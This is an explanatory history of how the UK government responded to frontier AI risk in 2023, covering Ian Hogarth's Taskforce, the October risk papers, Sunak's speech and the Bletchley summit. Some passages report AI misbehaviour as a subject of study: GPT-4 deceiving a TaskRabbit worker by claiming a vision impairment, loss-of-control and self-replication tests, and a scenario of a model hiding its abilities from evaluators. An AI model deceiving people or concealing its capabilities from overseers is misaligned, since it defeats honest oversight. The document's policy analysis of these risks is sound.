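# How the UK government acted on frontier AI risk in 2023

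## Why the government set up an AI taskforce, and what Ian Hogarth built

In 2023 the British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak became one of the first to treat the most capable AI models as a possible danger to public safety. Between April and November it set up a taskforce to test such models, published an assessment of their risks, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute. Officials came to call these models frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. As the most advanced models improve, a frontier model of 2023 no longer counts as one a few years later. Frontier AI is distinct from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can, though definitions vary. Much of the disagreement about the government's actions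 is over whether the models of 2023 showed that AGI was near, and whether ministers believed that they did.

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times that April, Hogarth (2023) gathered much of the evidence that was alarming people. Results on the bar exam for lawyers had risen from the bottom 10 per cent with GPT-3.5 to the top 10 per cent with GPT-4. In a safety test before GPT-4's release, researchers told the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

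The exam result shows a very large gain in one generation of models, on a test that people find hard. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, and Hogarth quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning against mistaking "performance for competence". In the Captcha example, GPT-4 could evidently produce a lie that served its goal, but the researchers had given it that goal.

The government set out its first AI policy of 2023 in a white paper that March. It proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and no new AI law. Ministers recalled in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that they had also promised to monitor AI risks centrally and adapt the framework as the technology changed. Under this approach, the medicines regulator could deal with AI in medical devices and the nuclear regulator with AI in the nuclear industry.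 General-purpose models were harder to fit in because they don't belong to any single regulator's field.

### From adoption to safety, March to June 2023

In late March more than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems "more powerful" than GPT-4. They wrote that AGI posed profound risks to humanity. Hogarth signed too, and described the aftermath. Some signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited disagreed with it. Of the three scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work underlying modern AI, Yoshua Bengio signed, Yann LeCun mocked the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton stood somewhere between them. Hinton had recently said that AGI might conceivably be less than five years away. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist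 Timnit Gebru, dismissed existentially dangerous AI as "hype" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Little of that alarm had reached the government by 24 April, when it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are AI systems that learn from huge volumes of data and can then do many different tasks; ChatGPT runs on one.) The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the new body mainly as an economic project. The taskforce would invest in infrastructure for such models and in public service procurement, start its first pilots in public services within six months and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The announcement suggested that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. Michelle Donelan, the Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary, called the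 safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop, but her reason was that people and businesses would not adopt what they did not trust.

The tone had changed a month later, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, from two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite exchange about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration putting AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and got each of them to agree that the government could test their latest models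 before release.

The declaration was presumably the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed it, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers in "a state of panic" in the weeks after it appeared. But the Center published the statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it in advance or TIME's sources confused two conversations. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought that claims of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action. This is plausible, but Sunak and the executives were already using the word "existential" before the public had seen the extinction statement. Sunak also received private advice in 2023 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,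 who briefed him on whether AI posed such a threat, the New Statesman (2026) reports.

On 12 June, Sunak (2023) set out the new position publicly in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He said that AI's pioneers were warning about "the most extreme risks of all", and that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". This funding was the £100 million from April, now given a different purpose. He also announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, and that Britain would host a summit on AI safety later in the year. He still made the economic case, and most of the speech invited technology companies to set up in Britain.

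According to TIME, officials had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" with the companies but none of the technical details, and nobody in Downing Street yet knew what it meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up the neural network. Anyone who has the weights can examine a model far more deeply than by typing questions to it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them over would set a precedent for every other government. Officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Some researchers worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass, so the companies agreed not to log them. The access depended on the companies' goodwill, and officials concluded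 that they had to stay on good terms with them.

### The argument of Hogarth's essay

Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and co-wrote the annual State of AI report. His April essay explains most fully why someone close to the Taskforce thought AI risk was urgent.

Hogarth began by writing that AGI usually means a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. He thought the abbreviation too tame and preferred "God-like AI", by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. This is a much stronger notion, since a machine could do any human job without being able to remake the world. Hogarth moves between the two ideas rather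 freely, although he later remarks that much of the debate depends on whether AGI turns out God-like or merely "human level".

A researcher at a London dinner in February had told Hogarth that AGI was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth noted that not everyone shared this view and that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. "We are not here yet", he wrote, and it was exceptionally difficult to predict when AGI would arrive.

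Part of the urgency came from the race between companies. Hogarth wrote that the computing power used to train AI models had grown by a factor of one hundred million in ten years, and that their abilities had jumped sharply as it grew. In 2012 one AGI start-up, DeepMind, had raised $23 million; by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them. Many of the people in charge admitted privately that they had no way to slow down and co-ordinate. Hogarth thought they believed that success would be hugely good for humanity, and had persuaded themselves that things would go better if their own organisation succeeded first.

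Meanwhile very few people were working on alignment, the research into giving AI systems goals that match human values. For the 2021 State of AI report, Hogarth and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 such researchers across the main AGI companies. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's, though these figures were two years old by the time of the essay and depend on who counts as an alignment researcher. Anthropic, where Hogarth held a small stake, was a large exception at 42 per cent. The count shows that alignment was neglected, but not how dangerous that was, which depends on how hard alignment is.

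His comparison with the first nuclear test supports the argument better. Before the 1945 test, physicists asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and they knew enough to calculate that this was almost impossible. Nobody could make a comparable calculation about the next large language model. If that is right, a government has reason to look inside the companies even if AGI is decades away, because the developers can't say what they are about to build.

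Hogarth wanted drastic controls on AI. Regulators would handle narrow, useful AI much as they handle new drugs, with trials before approval. Work on God-like AI would come under something like the rules for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments have at times halted. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would do all such work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. It would be illegal anywhere else, and nothing could leave for commercial use until it was provably safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory, as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. Both ideas have obvious difficulties. Since by his own account nobody understood how these models worked, requiring them to be "provably safe" amounted to a ban of unknown length. Cern never had to displace private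 companies that were already spending billions on the same work.

The major companies were waiting for new chips, and Hogarth expected models trained in 2024 to use as much as 100 times the computing power of the largest existing ones. Governments therefore had "a window through 2023" to take control by regulating access to the hardware. He did not expect them to use it, and thought the race would probably continue until a catastrophe alerted people to the danger.

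### How the Taskforce worked

The UK government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He answered directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the Taskforce was to have the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit responsible for buying Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

The Taskforce only partly resembled the vaccine unit. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an August 2026 article by Coleman and Lawrence, attributes the vaccine unit's success to measurable aims (a set number of doses by a set date), sweeping powers across departments with a ring-fenced budget, and permission to take risks. Hogarth had money, and the Prime Minister listened to him. But his Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose senior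 civil servant was answerable for its spending under the ordinary Treasury controls. It had no similarly measurable target and no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Hogarth did not bring the Island or the control of hardware into government either. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which took that name on 7 September, described its mission in its first progress report that day as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Hogarth wanted this done inside government because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". He named two dangers: models better at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and models better at biology could worsen biological threats. The report does not mention AGI. The second report, of 30 October,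 mentions it once, in a description of a new recruit's previous job. The Taskforce also kept aims from April. In their September update to Parliament, ministers still listed stronger British AI capability and uses of frontier models in the public sector among its tasks.

Hogarth's advisory board had seven members at first. Bengio sat on it with Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Three members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor, and Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, a technology investor who was helping to prepare the summit. Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher, became the taskforce's research director while keeping his post at Oxford. Ollie Ilott came from Sunak's private office to direct the civil servants. Civil Service World's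 *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that the government had picked him in August 2026 to lead a new, separate AI Taskforce.

Outside organisations did part of the Taskforce's work. ARC Evals had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, working for both companies. Trail of Bits brought cybersecurity expertise, and the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to design tests of social effects. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, was also a partner. By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partners. Apollo Research, one of the latest, was helping it understand loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system.

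Hogarth measured the team's growth in an unusual way, by adding up its members' years of experience. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. After 11 weeks the team had a combined total of over 50 years. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150 years, and Hogarth explained that persuading leading researchers to join had been the hardest part, since government could not match what companies paid. The increase is good evidence that the department could recruit people whom the companies also wanted, having started with almost nobody about four months earlier.

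The 150-year total is less useful as a measure of capacity, because it could mean fifteen people with ten years' experience each or fifty with three, and neither report gives a headcount. Some of those Hogarth named worked for the Taskforce only part of the time or for a limited period. The total also doesn't show how many models the team had tested, what it had found or whether any company had changed anything as a result. The Taskforce was still waiting for computing power too. It had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to launch Isambard-AI, but the supercomputer had not yet been built. Hogarth also had little time, since he expected a handful of companies to finish training markedly stronger models in the first half of 2024.

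### Objections and conflicts of interest

British technology firms mostly liked the appointment. UKTN (2023) quoted a start-up founder who called Hogarth a "great choice", though Ed Stacey, an investor, was only "cautiously supportive".

The sharpest criticism came in October, just before the summit, when The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). The investigation described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and Bengio's institute in Montreal had taken millions of dollars from Google. The Citizens also objected to the number of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose funders have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. It argued that big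 companies and this movement had together steered the government's attention towards a far-off apocalypse and away from present harms such as biased algorithms, monopoly and disinformation.

The rules on Hogarth's own investments were fairly strict. The June press release mentioned only that he would sell some holdings, but *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) gives the terms. Four of his investments fell within the Taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in three, Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that became one of the Taskforce's partners, although officials had not judged it to be in scope. The sales were at June 2023 prices, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took office. He had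 to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and to keep what he learned in the job from his outside interests. He remained a partner in his venture capital firm, Plural, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope.

Less was public about how conflicts of interest were handled for everyone else. Hogarth had written that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts policy. When Byline Times asked the department what that meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, it did not respond (*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, 2023). The Citizens documented connections, but no decision that those connections had changed. There were so few alignment researchers that it would have been hard to assemble an experienced team without such ties.

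Selling shares does not address the complaint about one school of thought. Hogarth argued in the essay that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both at once. His later hires partly reflect this view. Rumman Chowdhury, who joined in October, had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics and was to work on the effects of AI on society. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* also found the summit programme broader than critics had feared. But workers' rights were outside the Taskforce's brief, and the Trades Union Congress set up its own AI taskforce in September to draft a bill on them, as Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported.

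The question of closeness to companies came up again when two of the main figures of 2023 went to work for Anthropic. Sunak became a paid adviser in 2025, with the fees going to charity. ACOBA, the official committee that vets such jobs, held in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) that nobody could reasonably see the post as a reward for his decisions in office; he had met the company once, at the round table of May 2023. Clifford's move in September 2026 was more controversial because he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Officials had agreed that he could manage the conflict by standing aside from certain decisions, much as Hogarth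 had done. According to the minister's reply, McDonald (2026), Clifford decided to resign from ARIA four days after the Anthropic job became public.

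## What the government told the public about AI risk in October 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, the government published a discussion paper and two annexes on what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. Sunak presented them the next day in a speech at the Royal Society. The October papers are the best public record of what officials thought about AGI while ministers were building up the Taskforce and planning the summit.

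DSIT wrote the discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, as reading for the summit. A notice at the front stated that the paper did not represent government policy or the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it, among them Bengio and Christiano from the Taskforce's advisory board. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI*, after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. Annex A is headed "Not a statement of government policy". Officials drew on intelligence assessments to write Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which has no such disclaimer.

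Ministers were less cautious about the papers' status. Sunak called them "our analysis", and Donelan said in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that Britain was the first country to "formally summarise" the risks. The papers therefore show what officials had concluded and what ministers were willing to publish, but not that the cabinet believed everything in them. DSIT also acknowledged that it had focused on evidence for risks because it wanted to make the case for more research.

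### What the models of 2023 could do

DSIT's discussion paper used calculus questions to show how fast models were improving. GPT-3.5 had scored below most people, and GPT-4 scored around the human median. DSIT said the computing power used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, about half of Hogarth's figure. As models grew, they had become predictably better at guessing the next word of a text, the task they train on. These regularities, called scaling laws, are much less useful for predicting which practical abilities a larger model will have, and DSIT concluded that progress would probably stay fast for several years but that no one would be able to say what the next model would do. It doubted that the pace could last beyond 2030 without new methods, because spending on computing power was tripling each year and at that rate a single training run would cost more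 than $100 billion by then.

DSIT acknowledged that the models stated falsehoods confidently, did worse when someone reworded a familiar question, and had trouble staying on track in long tasks. AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of steps without human help, often got stuck in loops.

The risks fell into three groups: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms included unreliable information, disrupted labour markets and biased decisions. Misuse covered cyberattacks, disinformation and help with biological or chemical weapons, although DSIT noted that studies had not yet compared the models with an ordinary web search, so it was unclear whether the models gave an attacker any extra help.

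People could lose control gradually, by handing decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better, until taking those decisions back became too costly. An AI system could also actively reduce human control, and DSIT set two conditions for this. The system must be disposed to do it, either because somebody instructed it to or because it acquired a goal its developers did not intend. It must also be able to succeed when people try to stop it.

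Researchers had seen unintended goals in laboratory experiments, and there were early signs of the relevant capabilities. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model that favoured one view, and many of them moved towards that view. No system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet unaided, though agents could complete some of the steps. DSIT judged that these capabilities were "not sufficient to pose significant risks". This is the closest thing to an official assessment of the GPT-4 generation of models. It is reassuring, but it relied on testing methods that DSIT itself considered poor, because users kept finding abilities that developers had missed before release.

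### When AGI might arrive

The Government Office for Science reported in Annex A that surveys from 2011 to 2022 put the date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2068. Estimates from the experts it had consulted ranged more widely, from 2025 to 2070 or never. Several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033).

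DSIT's discussion paper gave different figures. In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would match human abilities generally by 2035. Some forecasts based on computing costs and the growth of research gave a similar probability. But "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect this within twenty years.

These figures can be reconciled. Someone can expect AGI to take more than twenty years, giving it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060, and still see a 10 per cent chance that it arrives by 2035. A minister could therefore accept the majority view and still have good reason to prepare.

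The evidence was not strong, though. The three surveys behind the 10 per cent figure had 406, 296 and 734 respondents, and at most a fifth of the people approached replied. Tests on two of the surveys found no significant bias from the low response rates, but people who worry about AI may still have been more likely to answer. To support its statement about most other researchers, DSIT cited one survey of language-technology specialists and an article by Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic. The Office did not claim that the experts it consulted were a representative sample.

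The Office also warned that many of those predicting imminent AGI had a commercial interest in doing so, because companies could attract investors and users more easily if people believed their models were powerful. Independent experts generally couldn't see how the models worked inside. The warning is fair, but the Office also thought that people inside the companies might have a clearer idea of what the next generation would do. Discounting their forecasts because of this bias would mean losing some of the best information. This was a good reason for the government to examine the models itself.

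The Office suggested that a focus on AGI "may not be productive". A model that far surpassed people at writing malicious code could do a great deal of damage, even if it was hopeless at other things and few would call it AGI. The Office therefore organised its paper around capabilities, and its case for taking the risks seriously does not depend on AGI being near.

Its most quoted finding was that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" a future frontier model posing an existential threat, defined as human extinction or the collapse of society. The Office gave no probability of its own. To pose such a threat, a model would have to gain some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and then defeat every attempt to stop it. According to the summary, many experts saw this as "highly unlikely". Both annexes reproduce the probability yardstick, a scale on which British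 intelligence analysts give each phrase a fixed range, and on it "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent. That would be a very high probability for human extinction, and the main text uses "very low likelihood" instead, so the Office was probably using the phrase in its everyday sense.

The Office also imagined five versions of 2030 against which policymakers could test their plans:

- **Unpredictable advanced AI:** open-source developers combine AI systems into highly capable agents, and terrorists begin trying to make biological weapons with them.
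- **AI disrupts the workforce:** fairly narrow systems automate jobs in some industries and provoke a public backlash.
- **AI "Wild West":** many moderately capable systems are in use, and the authorities can't keep up with fraud and other crime.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge:** a large company launches what appears to be AGI, and evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding its abilities from them.
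- **AI disappoints:** models improve only a little and investors move on.

AGI appears in only one of the five scenarios. The Office attached no probabilities to them and deliberately left out both new government action and any largely favourable future, so their general gloom reflects those choices and is not a forecast.

### The dated forecasts in Annex B

Annex B is much more specific because it mainly covers the period up to 2025. Officials expected generative AI (AI that creates text, images and other content) to amplify existing threats more than it created new ones. The table gives their main forecasts with the ranges from the yardstick.

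| Forecast | Official wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models by 2025 | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were previously beyond them | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks still struggle to get materials | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Criminals use AI to make scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
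| Physical security risks rise as AI enters infrastructure and other physical systems | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI speeds up work on some related technologies, such as biotechnology, by 2025 | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Technical progress slows by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

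The translation matters most for hacking. Officials thought it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking within about two years. Most people would find that reassuring, but the word meant roughly a one in three chance. Other forecasts are too vague to score. For example, officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but the yardstick has no range for "could". The paper that used secret intelligence was almost entirely about crime, terrorism and disinformation in the near future. Officials mentioned AGI only once, to note that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a step towards it.

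### Sunak's speech of 26 October

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) opened with his optimism about the technology, then turned to the dangers described in Annex B. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could completely lose control to a superintelligence. Sunak read out the extinction statement from May, then immediately played down the risk, saying that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen.

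The caveat received little attention in the press. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* led with extinction, and Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought "Dr Doom" an apt nickname for parts of the speech. But Sunak never mentioned AGI by name, and he gave no date for superintelligence. He argued that the consequences would be extremely serious if the risk materialised, and that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it. The second point is in some tension with Annex A, where officials had just advised readers to be wary of what those developers said about their technology.

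Sunak proposed that the state should test AI models, because companies should not be "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth also used. He argued that competition gave companies a reason to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. A new AI Safety Institute would examine new types of AI. He exaggerated when he claimed that only the developers were testing AI for safety. Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham researcher who works on biological risks, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* that companies already hired outside testers. His point still partly holds, because a company can choose whom it hires and outside testers don't usually have access to secret intelligence.

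He also defended inviting China to the summit, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power, and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science. The rest of the speech was about growth, and Sunak did not want to slow AI down. He promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, compared with the £100 million he had committed to the Taskforce.

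### Testing without legislation

A precaution against an unlikely disaster is worth its cost if the harm, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds that cost. If a government will spend £2 million to prevent one expected death, a catastrophe that killed all of Britain's roughly 67 million people would count as a loss of £134 trillion. The Taskforce's £100 million would then be well spent if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by one in 1.3 million.

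The weakness of this argument is that nobody knew how far testing would lower the chance of disaster, if at all, and a large enough harm would justify almost any precaution. The nearer risks are a better reason to test. Testing whether models can help with hacking or weapons is useful even if superintelligence never comes, and it also shows officials whether the larger danger is growing. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) agreed that governments should attend to unlikely disasters and gave Covid as the example. He added that Sunak's legacy would suffer if he turned out to have over-reacted.

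The same argument seems less convincing as a reason to avoid new laws. Sunak said that Britain would "not rush to regulate" because he wanted to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. When reporters pressed him, he replied that the government should "first build the understanding" and would be better placed to act once it knew what the risks were, "if they manifest themselves" (City A.M., *Rishi Sunak*). Waiting is reasonable for fraud or biased decisions, where a government can learn from early cases and then legislate, but it is a poor plan for loss of control, which might be permanent.

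A law does not have to depend on understanding how a model works. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science had listed measures such as requiring developers to report the training of large models and to carry out safety assessments. Parliament could have required companies to let officials test their models, so that Sunak's policy did not rely on the companies' goodwill. DSIT had also given economic reasons that supported binding rules. It compared AI to pollution, where the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, and warned that a developer who adopted strict safety standards alone might fall behind competitors.

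The better arguments for waiting were practical. Gill thought that holding back kept the government agile while the technology was changing so quickly. Gill and Shepley (2023) argued in *Government* that strict British limits on developing AI would achieve little, because developers could move abroad and the limits would only gain time. They allowed a possible exception if existential threats from AGI came closer. So they thought the nearness of AGI mattered to the case for burdensome restrictions, but not to the case for testing. Their objection is much weaker against a simple duty to report or to allow tests, which would put little burden on a developer. Sunak had a good case for state testing and for avoiding detailed technical rules, but not for having no law at all.

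### Criticism of the speech

Many critics thought Sunak was worrying about the wrong things. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter complaining that the summit focused too much on speculative risks and neglected harms in "the here and now" (Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*). In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Ben Brooks of Stability AI objected to the focus on "a small basket of speculative risks" and said too few people were discussing a collapse of competition. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer whom the Government Office for Science had consulted, doubted that thinking about long-term risks without data could achieve much. He wanted researchers to study failures that had already happened, such as those of San Francisco's robotaxis. His colleague Matthias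 Holweg said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that AI was several stages of development away from going out of control.

The criticism fits the summit and the headlines better than the October papers. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who did not admire the speech, was relieved that the papers dealt more with known, near-term risks than he had expected. Wheeler did not think they were over-hyped and argued that safeguards must be in place well before anyone is certain that superintelligence is coming.

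Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, was one of the few who welcomed the refusal to regulate. His research suggested that language models had no emergent reasoning abilities, meaning abilities that appear unplanned as models grow, and were instead following examples in their instructions, drawing on memory and using their skill with language. He concluded that developers could release them without fear of hidden dangerous abilities, and that larger models were unlikely to start reasoning. This seriously challenged the view that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI, but a model that only follows instructions can still help a criminal. His argument was also mainly about size, and the discussion paper lists several other ways to make a model more capable, such as better training data and giving it tools.

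Others said Sunak was doing too little. Mittelstadt said the government was letting companies decide what it was possible to regulate. Kieran Zucker, a health data researcher at Leeds, said in the Science Media Centre's collection that Sunak had criticised companies for marking their own homework and then let them carry on, while promoting the use of tools whose safety he admitted was unknown. Jeff Clune, a Canadian computer scientist who had just joined other researchers in calling for more government action, wanted to "start focusing on trying to get ahead of the problem", according to The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023). Labour's Peter Kyle complained there were still no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

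Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, considered existential risks "certainly not imminent" but wanted work on regulation to begin at once because international agreements take so long to negotiate. The parliamentary timetable was another reason to start early. In August the House of Commons technology committee had called for a "tightly-focused AI Bill" in the next session (Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report*). The committee warned that unless the government announced one in November 2023, the coming election would prevent any such law from passing until the end of 2025 (Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*), so declining to rush legislation could delay it by two years.

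Parliament's committees later took up both lines of criticism. In February 2024 the Lords communications committee found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety (SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The committee agreed that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and, according to DIGIT, called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models. The Commons committee had softened its position by its final report in May 2024, which recommended legislation only if the existing approach proved insufficient (Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable*).

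## The Bletchley Park summit and Declaration

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met at Bletchley Park, a British codebreaking centre during the Second World War. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the five objectives officials had set in September: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for working on them together, agreement on what individual companies should do, joint research on evaluations and standards, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. Under the last objective, the UK announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa.

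Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the hurry to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished building GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Like DSIT, he thought nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, but he considered the risk from existing ones "relatively low". He wanted to act quickly because of the next generation of models, and his argument did not depend on AGI being close.

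### The two days, and China's part in them

The first day consisted of eight roundtables, four on types of risk and four on what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do. The chairs' notes, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are blunter than anything the countries signed. The misuse group concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. This went a little further than DSIT, which a week earlier had thought it unclear whether the models gave attackers any extra help.

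Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the group on loss of control. Its members found current systems fairly easy to control because the systems needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. They concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk". For future models, they repeated the Government Office for Science's finding that there was not enough evidence to rule one out. They nevertheless thought it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development in the near term. This was close to what the signatories of the March open letter had wanted, but the Declaration did not include it.

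On the second day of the summit, Sunak chaired a small meeting where "like-minded" governments and AI companies discussed testing, while Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all the countries present.

China took part on both days, although the British government was reluctant to discuss its presence on the second. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and his delegation asked for developing countries to have a larger voice in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu did not appear in the next day's handshakes or group photograph, and Sunak did not answer directly when a journalist asked why China had been left out. Wu's ministry then announced that he had attended a ministerial meeting that day, Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported.

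Clifford's evidence clears up most of the confusion. Wu attended Donelan's meeting but not Sunak's. China signed the Declaration and agreed to the scientific report that Bengio was to lead, but it did not join the statement on testing. Clifford denied any disagreement, saying that officials had always intended that session for countries with shared values and long-standing security co-operation. This is a good reason, since the tests would draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. His other argument, that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western ones had none inside it, is less convincing. The roundtable on international action had noted the day before that a system built in one country can quickly be deployed in another, and the guest list included Alibaba and Tencent.

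### What the Declaration commits countries to

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI much as British officials did, but adds narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. According to Clifford, the definition had been contentious before the negotiations began.

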